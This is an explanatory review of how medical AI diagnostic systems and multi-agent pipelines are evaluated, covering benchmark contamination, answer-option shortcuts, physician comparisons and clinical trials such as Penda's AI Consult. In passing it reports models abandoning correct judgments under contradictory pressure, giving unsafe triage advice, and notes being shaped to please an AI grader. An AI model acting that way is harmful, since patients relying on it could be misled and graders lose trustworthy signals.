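A gain of that size is possible only if the baseline scored 47% or less, so at least half of those tool-using agents must have started from a model that failed most of the test. Those models probably lacked something the test required, such as a calculator or a patient's record. The gains would then be good evidence for giving models tools, but not for the claim that pipelines improve reasoning. MDIA's headline 14.6-point lead over GPT-5.4 alone doesn't isolate the effect of the pipeline either, because MDIA runs on Gemini models.

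The unbroken run of successes is also suspicious, because pipelines quite often scored lower than a single model in the comparisons above. If published studies almost never report such a result, either their baselines were weak or teams whose pipelines failed didn't publish. MDAgents shows how much results can change when someone else runs the test. Zhu, He and colleagues note that its developers reported better results than other methods on seven of ten tasks. When Zhu, He and colleagues tested it on MedQA, it scored 8.5 points lower than the same model with a step-by-step prompt. It also scored lower than a single model in three of its four results on MedicalAgentsBench.

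None of these studies compares a model from the second half of 2026 inside a pipeline with the same model alone. The X-ray study is from October 2026, but its models are older. The effect of adding a panel of agents to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore unknown, though the trend suggests it would be small unless the panel brought new information. Testing this would be affordable, since all of Shao and colleagues' experiments together cost $226.17.

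## What a high score does and does not show

A hospital can't assume that a pipeline will do as well with its patients as it did on a benchmark, even if the pipeline beat its own base model on the same cases and the grader agreed well with doctors. The answers might have been in the model's training data, the test cases might be unlike ordinary patients, or the questions might contain clues that no patient provides. A lead over doctors also depends on who the doctors were and what they were allowed to use.

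### Contamination

A model trained on a published case might match the opening sentences to that case and reproduce the diagnosis without reasoning from the evidence. It would get the same score as a model that had reached the diagnosis by reasoning.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* keeps its CPC cases behind a paywall, but *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* acknowledges that some models may have trained on them. That possibility weakens comparisons with doctors more than comparisons between a pipeline and its base model, which have the same training.

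Microsoft's researchers used the 56 newest SDBench cases, from 2024 and 2025, to check for contamination. The systems generally did better on these cases than on older ones. If they had mostly been recalling answers, their accuracy should have dropped on cases published after their training ended, so memory is unlikely to explain most of their success.

Memorization could still have a smaller effect. The preprint describes the new cases as "provably outside the training corpora" in a figure caption, but claims this for only the majority of them in the main text. The set of new cases is also small. Suppose a system can solve 80% of cases by reasoning and has also memorized a quarter of the older ones. It would score 85% on the older cases and 80% on the new ones. With 248 older cases and 56 new ones, chance alone can shift the difference by more than ten points either way, so a five-point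 gap could easily go unnoticed.

The new cases may also have been easier, which would hide the effect of memory. The doctors in the preprint answered only the 56 new cases, so their answers can't show whether the older cases were harder.

Held-out cases also go out of date, because a case that was new to o3 may be in a later model's training data. IT之家 reports that MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both newer than o3. SDBench's 304 consecutive cases span 2017 to 2025, so only about 40 new cases appear each year. A score near 80% on 40 cases would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

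The MIMIC-IV records behind MIRA's patients and SDBench's emergency cases may be in training data too. A hospital record is probably harder for a model to recall than a well-known case, because articles don't retell it. But outsiders can't inspect the training data of the leading commercial models to check.

Unpublished records offer better protection against contamination. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the records of the 76 emergency patients came directly from a hospital's files, and o1 still did at least as well as two internists. Contamination may raise scores on public cases somewhat, but it probably isn't the main reason models do well on them.

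### Which patients the cases leave out

Journals choose unusual or instructive cases, usually ones that somebody solved. The diagnoses in SDBench's journal cases range from Covid-19 pneumonia to tumor-induced low blood sugar in a newborn. Because none of the patients is healthy, a system that suspects serious disease in everyone would rarely be wrong.

The person who writes up a case already knows how it ended, so an article about the man with the infected heart valve would mention the pulled tooth and leave out many findings that did not help with the diagnosis. Rao and colleagues' study of 21 models suggests how much this selection helps. According to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the pertinent information, even though they were weak at the earlier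 steps.

The early steps may have been graded too strictly. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that medical students scored each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, so a reasonable list that differed from the manual's could have lost points. Still, deciding which information is relevant is a large part of a doctor's job, and much of that work is already done in a finished case report.

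Medical students learn that when they hear hoofbeats, they should think of horses, not zebras. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether MAI-DxO is good at finding zebras rather than recognizing horses. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a disease after a test result, shows why the difference matters:

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive)

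The denominator counts everyone who tests positive, with or without the disease. Suppose a blood test for a rare disease is positive in 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. One in five of the journal patients with a certain set of symptoms has the disease, compared with one in 1,000 of the patients with those symptoms in a family practice. For 10,000 patients in each setting, the results would be:

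| | Journal cases | Family practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 10 |
| True positives | 1,800 | 9 |
| False positives | 400 | about 500 |
| Chance of disease after a positive test | 82% | 1.8% |

A system that diagnosed the disease after every positive test would be right 82% of the time in the journal cases but only 2% of the time in the family practice. In the family practice, about 500 people without the disease might have scans or biopsies to find nine who have it.

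A model may score high on journal cases partly because it expects rare diseases, which is sensible for those cases. A good system would expect them less in ordinary patients, but accuracy on journal cases can't show whether a model does this. The probability estimates from o1-preview are mixed evidence, since its estimate for coronary disease after a positive stress test was about right but its estimate for urinary tract infection was far too high.

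ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO led physicians by about 34 points on SDBench's newer emergency cases, compared with 47 on the journal cases.

However, ICT&health describes these as emergency department admission records, so they probably include few people who could safely have gone home. To measure false alarms, a benchmark needs to include patients with minor illnesses or none, and to penalize unnecessary tests and frightening diagnoses. Cortico's MedSafe-Dx is one of the few medical benchmarks that do something similar.

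### Shortcuts in the questions

The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal part of the answer. In 2025 a team led by Suhana Bedi tested how much models rely on this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that a clinical expert checked each altered question and that 68 were usable.

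An altered question about the man with the murmur might list lymphoma, tuberculosis, lupus and "None of the other answers" as options. A model that recognized endocarditis would choose the last option, while one that picked whichever disease best fit night sweats and weight loss might choose lymphoma.

PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all of which were instructed to reason step by step. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These may be total errors or only the additional ones caused by the change. Either way, the results differ widely, and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, did much better than Llama.

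The study's conclusion that models match patterns instead of reasoning is too broad for this evidence. A test-taker has to be sure that every other option is wrong to choose "None of the other answers", but only has to pick the best option on the original question. A model may also have learned from other exams that "None of the other answers" is rarely correct. Doctors might do worse on the altered questions too, so the drop would be easier to interpret if doctors had taken both versions.

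PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* explains why Bedi's team altered the questions. Most models had struggled with administrative tasks and clinical decision support in an earlier set of 35 benchmarks, and the researchers suspected that pattern matching wasn't enough for such work.

Nobody appears to have repeated the substitution on the flagship models of late 2026, although running the 68 questions would cost very little. The closest evidence is Nananukul and Kejriwal's September test, in which every model did worse without the answer options. So newer models still benefit from seeing the options, but the test doesn't show whether wrong options would mislead them.

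*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max after altering the narrative around a case, for example by adding emotional language or contradictions. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on one of the study's measures by 39%. In five of 40 cases with a contradiction, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment while the other three models kept theirs. But each of the four models changed its judgment about which problems were urgent only about 5% of the time. GPT-5's weakness in this study therefore seems to depend on the kind of pressure.

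Microsoft researchers ran the most detailed tests in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They gave six models multiple-choice questions with medical images, then removed or changed parts of each question. They selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. For a test that swapped the images, they used 40 questions whose answers depended on a specific visual feature.

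| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 questions, complete | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| Image removed | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Image removed, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 31.4% |
| Image removed, all wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 20.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| 40 questions, original image | 83.3% | 80.8% | 76.7% |
| The same 40, with an image that fits a different option | 51.7% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

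Without the image, the three models scored almost twice as high as guessing would, so they were getting information from somewhere else. Their accuracy fell to about chance when unrelated options replaced the wrong ones, which suggests the clue was in the set of options. Exam writers often use diseases similar to the right answer as the wrong options, so an option that resembles several others is a good guess. The models may also have recognized the set of options from their training data, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

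The reordering test is weaker evidence of fragility. After the reordering, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without images but eight more with them, and chance could explain changes of that size.

The results with swapped images are more worrying. A model that relied on the image should have changed its answer to fit the new one, but accuracy fell by 24 to 33 points for the three models in the table. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some replacement images may have been harder to read. The unchanged text may also have still favored the original diagnosis, which could have misled a doctor too. Without doctors' scores on the swapped questions, it's hard to know how much of the drop is due to a fault in the models.

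The scoring penalizes models for refusing to interpret a missing scan, even though that is the right response on a ward. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer, which put it far below models that guessed.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve these problems. On samples from two of the benchmarks, it lowered the accuracy of every model except the small o4-mini. When a model misread an image at the start, its later reasoning often reinforced the mistake. A pipeline with repeated rounds of discussion about the same misread scan could also reinforce the mistake.

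CPC cases and SDBench require the system to name the diagnosis itself, so it cannot use shortcuts that depend on answer options. This is one reason to trust them more than exam questions, even though their patients are unusual.

### The doctors in the comparison

Microsoft reported in a preprint that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The revised study in *Science* tested physicians under more favorable conditions, and the ratio fell. The table combines figures from the preprint, EconoTimes and ICT&health.

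| Comparison | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, journal cases, no references | 19.9% | 79.9% | 4.0 |
| *Science*, journal cases, no references | 22% | 83.2% | 3.8 |
| *Science*, journal cases, with textbooks and online references | 36.1% | 83.2% | 2.3 |
| *Science*, emergency cases | 46.8% | 80.3% | 1.7 |

The 21 physicians in the preprint practiced in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians completed about 36 cases each. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. The most accurate physician scored 41%, below GPT-4o's 49.3% without the pipeline.

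The researchers banned search engines because physicians could have found the published cases online. The ban was reasonable, but it also removed tools that doctors use every day. In the *Science* version, physicians with references scored 14 points higher than those without, compared with the four points that the pipeline added to GPT-5's score.

The preprint's physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, which may also have encouraged them to hurry. Someone working through dozens of hard cases in a chat window may settle for a likely answer sooner than a doctor with one patient and several days.

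The larger issue is that the physicians worked alone on cases that a hospital would give to a specialist or a team. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer in the woman with breathlessness and swelling would refer her to someone who treats it. The referral could be excellent care, but SDBench would mark it wrong unless the doctor also named the disease. The preprint raises the question of whether to compare AI systems with individual physicians or whole hospital teams. EconoTimes reports that the *Science* study didn't include specialist teams either.

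The preprint's main chart also compares AI results on all 304 cases with physicians' results on the 56 newest. This mismatch probably didn't exaggerate the AI systems' lead, since they generally did better on those 56 than on the full set.

The physicians' 46.8% on emergency cases is useful for comparing them with MAI-DxO on this test, but it isn't an estimate of how often emergency doctors are right. The physicians couldn't see or examine anyone, and their answers had to match the diagnosis in an old record. In two other simulations, physicians were right in roughly 70% to 80% of cases, but the specialists in the MIRA study faced only eight possible conditions, and the two internists in Brodeur's emergency experiment had the record up to admission.

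A fairer comparison would let doctors use their usual references, but not the published case. They would have enough time, a familiar record system and the option of consulting a specialist. The judge would credit appropriate referrals and penalize false alarms for both doctors and AI systems. Some doctors would also work with the AI system, since hospitals are more likely to give it to doctors than to replace them with it. Such a study would be expensive, which helps explain why researchers keep reusing old physician scores.

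MAI-DxO would probably still do better than a generalist working alone on rare journal cases, because it leads doctors who had references by 47 points and no single change to the test conditions seems likely to remove all of that lead. Its performance relative to a specialist team is much less certain because nobody has tested that comparison.

### Testing the tests against real records

These problems all concern construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is said to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should check this before they use a benchmark to rank models. The paper borrows its method from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as depression directly, so they check whether a questionnaire's scores agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses and whether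 its questions cover the range of symptoms.

Researchers have studied whether doctors' licensing exam scores are related to their later professional success. A good score may be informative about a doctor because the doctor has also examined patients and worked on wards. A language model can get the same score without that experience, so the relationship may not hold for the model. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years tested models on public benchmarks based on medical exams.

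They then tested MedQA against a large hospital's records. For each question, they took the correct drug or diagnosis and found ten patients whose doctors had written it in the assessment and plan section of their notes. A model that knew enough to answer the exam question should also have been able to make the matching decision for those patients. For each model, the researchers calculated:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching MedQA question)

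If exam answers predicted performance on real cases perfectly, α would be 1. For GPT-4, α was 0.29, almost the same as its overall accuracy of 28% on the real cases, so a correct exam answer gave almost no information about how the model would do with the matching patients. For Llama 3, α was 0.56 and overall accuracy was 48%, so its exam answers were slightly more informative.

The exam was also a poor guide to which models would do better on real cases. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and Llama 3 scored 54%, but Llama 3 did much better on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between exam and real-case scores modest, but the figures they report for seven models give a correlation of about −0.06, which is close to zero. Seven models are too few to estimate it well, however.

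GPT-4's result is also hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer to the hospital cases. Every model's score probably dropped partly because the real cases, unlike the exam questions, had no answer options. Matching by diagnosis is also crude, since two patients with endocarditis can need quite different reasoning. The experiment shows that this kind of check is feasible, but it doesn't reliably estimate MedQA's validity, especially for current models.

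The researchers also found that, compared with hospital notes, MedQA had proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment, and that its cases contained far fewer medical concepts. The comparison doesn't depend on which models they tested, so it should still hold.

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers can't simply replace exams with tests on real hospital records, because many hospitals can't share their data for privacy reasons. They propose that hospitals test models locally on both public benchmarks and their own cases, then publish only how well the two sets of scores agree. They also point out that choices made in building a test from real records can make it misleading. For example, the MIRA researchers excluded patients whose first diagnosis in the emergency department had changed by discharge.

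Benchmarks outside medicine have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and warns that claims can be poorly supported when a task is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure. It includes a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

Researchers could check SDBench similarly by running ten or more systems, some with pipelines and some without, on both SDBench and a hospital's unpublished records. If the systems that did best on SDBench also did best on the hospital's patients, the benchmark would be a sound basis for choosing between them. If adding a pipeline raised scores only on SDBench, the pipeline's benefit would probably be specific to that benchmark. The records would have to include people who turned out to have nothing seriously wrong, so that researchers could also count how many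 of them each system would have sent for a biopsy.

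## What happens when clinicians and patients use these systems

Doctors and patients decide what to tell a system and whether to follow its advice. A system that does well on a benchmark can therefore fail to help them, so researchers have to study people using it to learn whether it helps.

Studies of clinicians and patients using these systems measure different outcomes, which support different conclusions. If a doctor uses a system while treating a man with an infected heart valve, a study could check whether the doctor's diagnosis matched a reference diagnosis or whether the man recovered. It could also have other doctors look for errors in his care, such as starting antibiotics before taking blood cultures. Evidence that a system improves diagnosis is only weak evidence that it improves health, because a doctor can diagnose a disease correctly and still treat it badly, and many patients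 get better despite an error in their care.

### Doctors working with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders, who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

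In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those without it, while GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports a confidence interval for the two-point difference of −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh's team suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but didn't test any of these explanations.

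Two other randomized trials that also tested the model alone suggest that doctors don't always waste the advice of a better model, although the result above is often taken to mean that they do. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists the scores from all three trials.

| Trial | Measure | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
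| McDuff, 2025 | Right diagnosis in a list of ten, 302 CPC cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh, 2025 | Management reasoning, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

In Goh's diagnostic trial, access to GPT-4 closed two points of the 18-point gap between the doctors and the model. In McDuff's trial, the model's help closed half of the gap, and in the management trial it closed about 90%. One possible reason is that a doctor can easily add a missing step from the model's plan to her own, but has to give up her conclusion to accept a different diagnosis.

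*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the adjusted gain in management was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and that doctors spent about 119 more seconds per case. The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, reports that only 24% of the 92 doctors used GPT models at least weekly. Doctors can evidently benefit without much practice, so inexperience alone probably doesn't explain the weak result in diagnosis.

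How a tool presents its advice may matter more. *From Tool to Teammate* responded to Goh's diagnostic result with a trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with a clinician. The clinician and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion before forming their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

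These scores were not significantly different from the model's, so the collaboration provided most of the benefit that was missing in 2024. But it isn't clear that the clinicians added anything to the model's answer, since they could have scored about the same by copying it.

### Certified software that saved time

In 2026 a German and Norwegian team tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool for doctors. The tool has carried the European Union's CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use, since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, called ALLIANCE. The team randomly assigned 82 doctors at seven institutions to diagnose three published rheumatology cases with or without the tool. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. Doctors without the tool could use any resource except language models, according to a copy of the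 trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah.

Doctors with Prof. Valmed ranked the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the other group, but took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds that before the doctors consulted anything, the scores were 22.2% and 23.3%, respectively. These percentages fit a rise from 28 to 42 correct answers in each group, so looking things up helped both groups equally.

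In this trial, Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, no better than doctors with ordinary references, so doctors using it had no extra accuracy to gain. Yesil Science's conclusion that the model's raw capability failed to produce better human decisions may be true of Goh's diagnostic trial, but it doesn't fit this one. This trial also had only about 120 answers per group, so chance could shift the difference between groups by about 12 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

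The doctors' confidence is more worrying. In the Prof. Valmed group, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% after the doctors used the tool, while their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%. A doctor who is too sure of an answer may stop looking for a better one. The control group was overconfident too, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had a more favorable result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found that students using a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. The students using the model averaged 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the control group. They may have spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions, which would explain how they outperformed it. But the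 two trials used different participants and tools, so comparing them can't establish this.

### Where members of the public lose the answer

Patients have a harder task than doctors because they may not know which symptoms matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant imagined being a patient in a written scenario, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

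The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action, and four other doctors supplied the relevant conditions.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. A control group without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

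Much of the loss occurred because participants didn't give the models all the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, roughly 26 points less often than when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

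People also often failed to use correct suggestions. In about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

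The models were partly to blame. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model advised a participant in Britain to call both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

The man with night sweats could easily fail to get the right answer in the same way. He might ask a chatbot whether stress could be making him tired, which invites a yes-or-no answer, and never mention the tooth.

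The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the study gives reason for caution about tests that replace patients with software. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the participants, the results were better than with real people and only weakly predicted which conversations would go wrong. MIRA's scores also come from simulated patients, so they may be too high.

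A conversation doesn't always lose so much information. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarizes an earlier test of Google's AMIE in which actors played patients in 159 scenarios. AMIE included the right diagnosis among its first three 90% of the time, compared with 76% for 20 primary care physicians. Google had trained AMIE to take a medical history, and the actors were there to portray a case, which probably helped. But these scores measure the system's own list of diagnoses, not whether patients understood its advice.

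### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. When an officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, Penda's AI Consult tool automatically sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model checks the officer's work and returns a green, yellow or red signal with reasons. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

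This design avoids one problem in Bean's study, because nobody has to decide when to ask for help or how to phrase the request. But the model receives only what the officer has typed. If the officer never asks the patient about a pulled tooth, AI Consult can suggest taking a fuller history but can't supply the answer.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its officers. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the records, without knowing which officers had the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the study's relative reductions and its estimates of the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

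| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are useful reductions, equivalent to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. But the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult.

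The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a κ between 0.22 and 0.29. Because they didn't know who had the tool, random disagreement would be more likely to hide a benefit than to create one. A more serious problem is that they judged the written record, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be better documentation of the same care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

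GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of records showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers may have been revising their notes in ways that a language model rates more highly. That possibility is a good reason not to rely only on a model to grade work that another model has influenced.

Most of the tool's benefit came after officers received continuing coaching and feedback. In the first month, officers with the tool had only initial training, and both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The software also ran for the group without AI, but those officers couldn't see its alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers with the tool and showed each officer how often they left alerts unresolved. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

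The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% in the first month to 16.0% in the main period. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during that first month, so coaching may not explain the whole increase. The officers also seem to have learned from the tool, because the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Penda was also unwilling to make officers wait for the model, and it chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. A pipeline that takes more than a minute to produce advice, as AMIE's background agent does, would be hard to use this way.

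The effect on patients' health is less clear. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits but reached only about 39% of them. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

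Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm. Two of the reports involved deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who didn't have access to the tool and so couldn't see the several red alerts it had produced in the background. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool recommended oxygen, but the officer may never have seen the alerts because the software didn't yet display them reliably.

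### A trial that measured treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance for the tool but had no role in the analysis.

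The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure, without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

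The adjusted result favors the tool although the raw numbers don't, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another, Pipeline, contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjustment is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment and isn't significant is weak evidence that the tool helps.

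In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for any tool. They report that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as hospitalization and death could require more than 100,000 patients.

AI Consult improved the panel's ratings of care. In 2,000 records, officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71% higher odds for their treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Although some of these groups were small, one might expect at least a few of these decisions to improve if care had improved as much as the overall ratings suggest.

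Better-rated care may not have measurably improved health partly because most errors probably do no harm within two weeks. In Korom's study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in this trial, which took place in the same network. Preventing one of those errors would therefore usually not change the 14-day result.

The officers also ignored much of the advice. The panel reviewed the tool's output for 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after that study ended, so some officers in the control group may have learned from AI Consult, which would make the groups more alike.

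Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent the child home, where the defect might not have caused an obvious problem for weeks. The trial could easily have missed a benefit like this, though we can't tell from one case how often it happens.

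Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe, which is a stronger claim than their data support. None of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, appeared related to the tool. But the panel judged 4.2% of the advice it reviewed at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the researchers say the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

The tool's model calls cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower in the AI group, so the savings may at least cover the calls. This comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

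The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. GPT-4o is now old, and a late-2026 model might give better advice. But the panel already found most of GPT-4o's advice acceptable, so a better model would have limited benefit unless officers also followed its advice more often.

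### Microsoft's planned hospital study

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with the system and that researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. As of late October 2026, Microsoft hadn't given a start date.

This would be an advance on SDBench, which doesn't test what happens when a patient forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. The study could show how much accuracy MAI-DxO loses when patients supply its information, the step at which many conversations in Bean's study went wrong.

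The planned comparison, however, measures agreement with physicians. If MAI-DxO and a physician disagree, the researchers will need a later test result or follow-up visit to find out which was right. To learn whether the system reduces errors or improves health, they would have to let it influence some patients' care and compare those patients with similar ones who receive usual care.

The study could also help settle whether the pipeline is worth using. AI Consult makes a single call to GPT-4o for each check, and none of the trials with doctors or patients compared a pipeline with its own base model. If Microsoft also had some patients talk to the base model alone, with an equally careful prompt, it could find out whether the five simulated doctors are better than the base model at getting the facts from a real person.

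## Expert review before and during clinical use

Before a hospital adopts a system, clinicians can grade a sample of its answers to estimate how often it makes mistakes and judge whether it is safe enough to use. Once it is in use, clinicians can check its advice about each patient before anyone acts on it, but this protects the patient from a mistake only if the clinician recognizes it.

### Judging whether a system is ready

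Suppose a system gives this answer about the man with the infected heart valve: "Bacterial endocarditis. Start amoxicillin tablets today and arrange a heart scan." A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would mark it correct, but a specialist would object to the tablets, to starting them before taking blood cultures, and to the failure to check for a penicillin allergy.

Reviewers should therefore rate possible harm, important omissions and the quality of the reasoning separately from the diagnosis. Most studies don't do this. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assessed safety, uncertainty and the traceability of evidence less consistently than accuracy.

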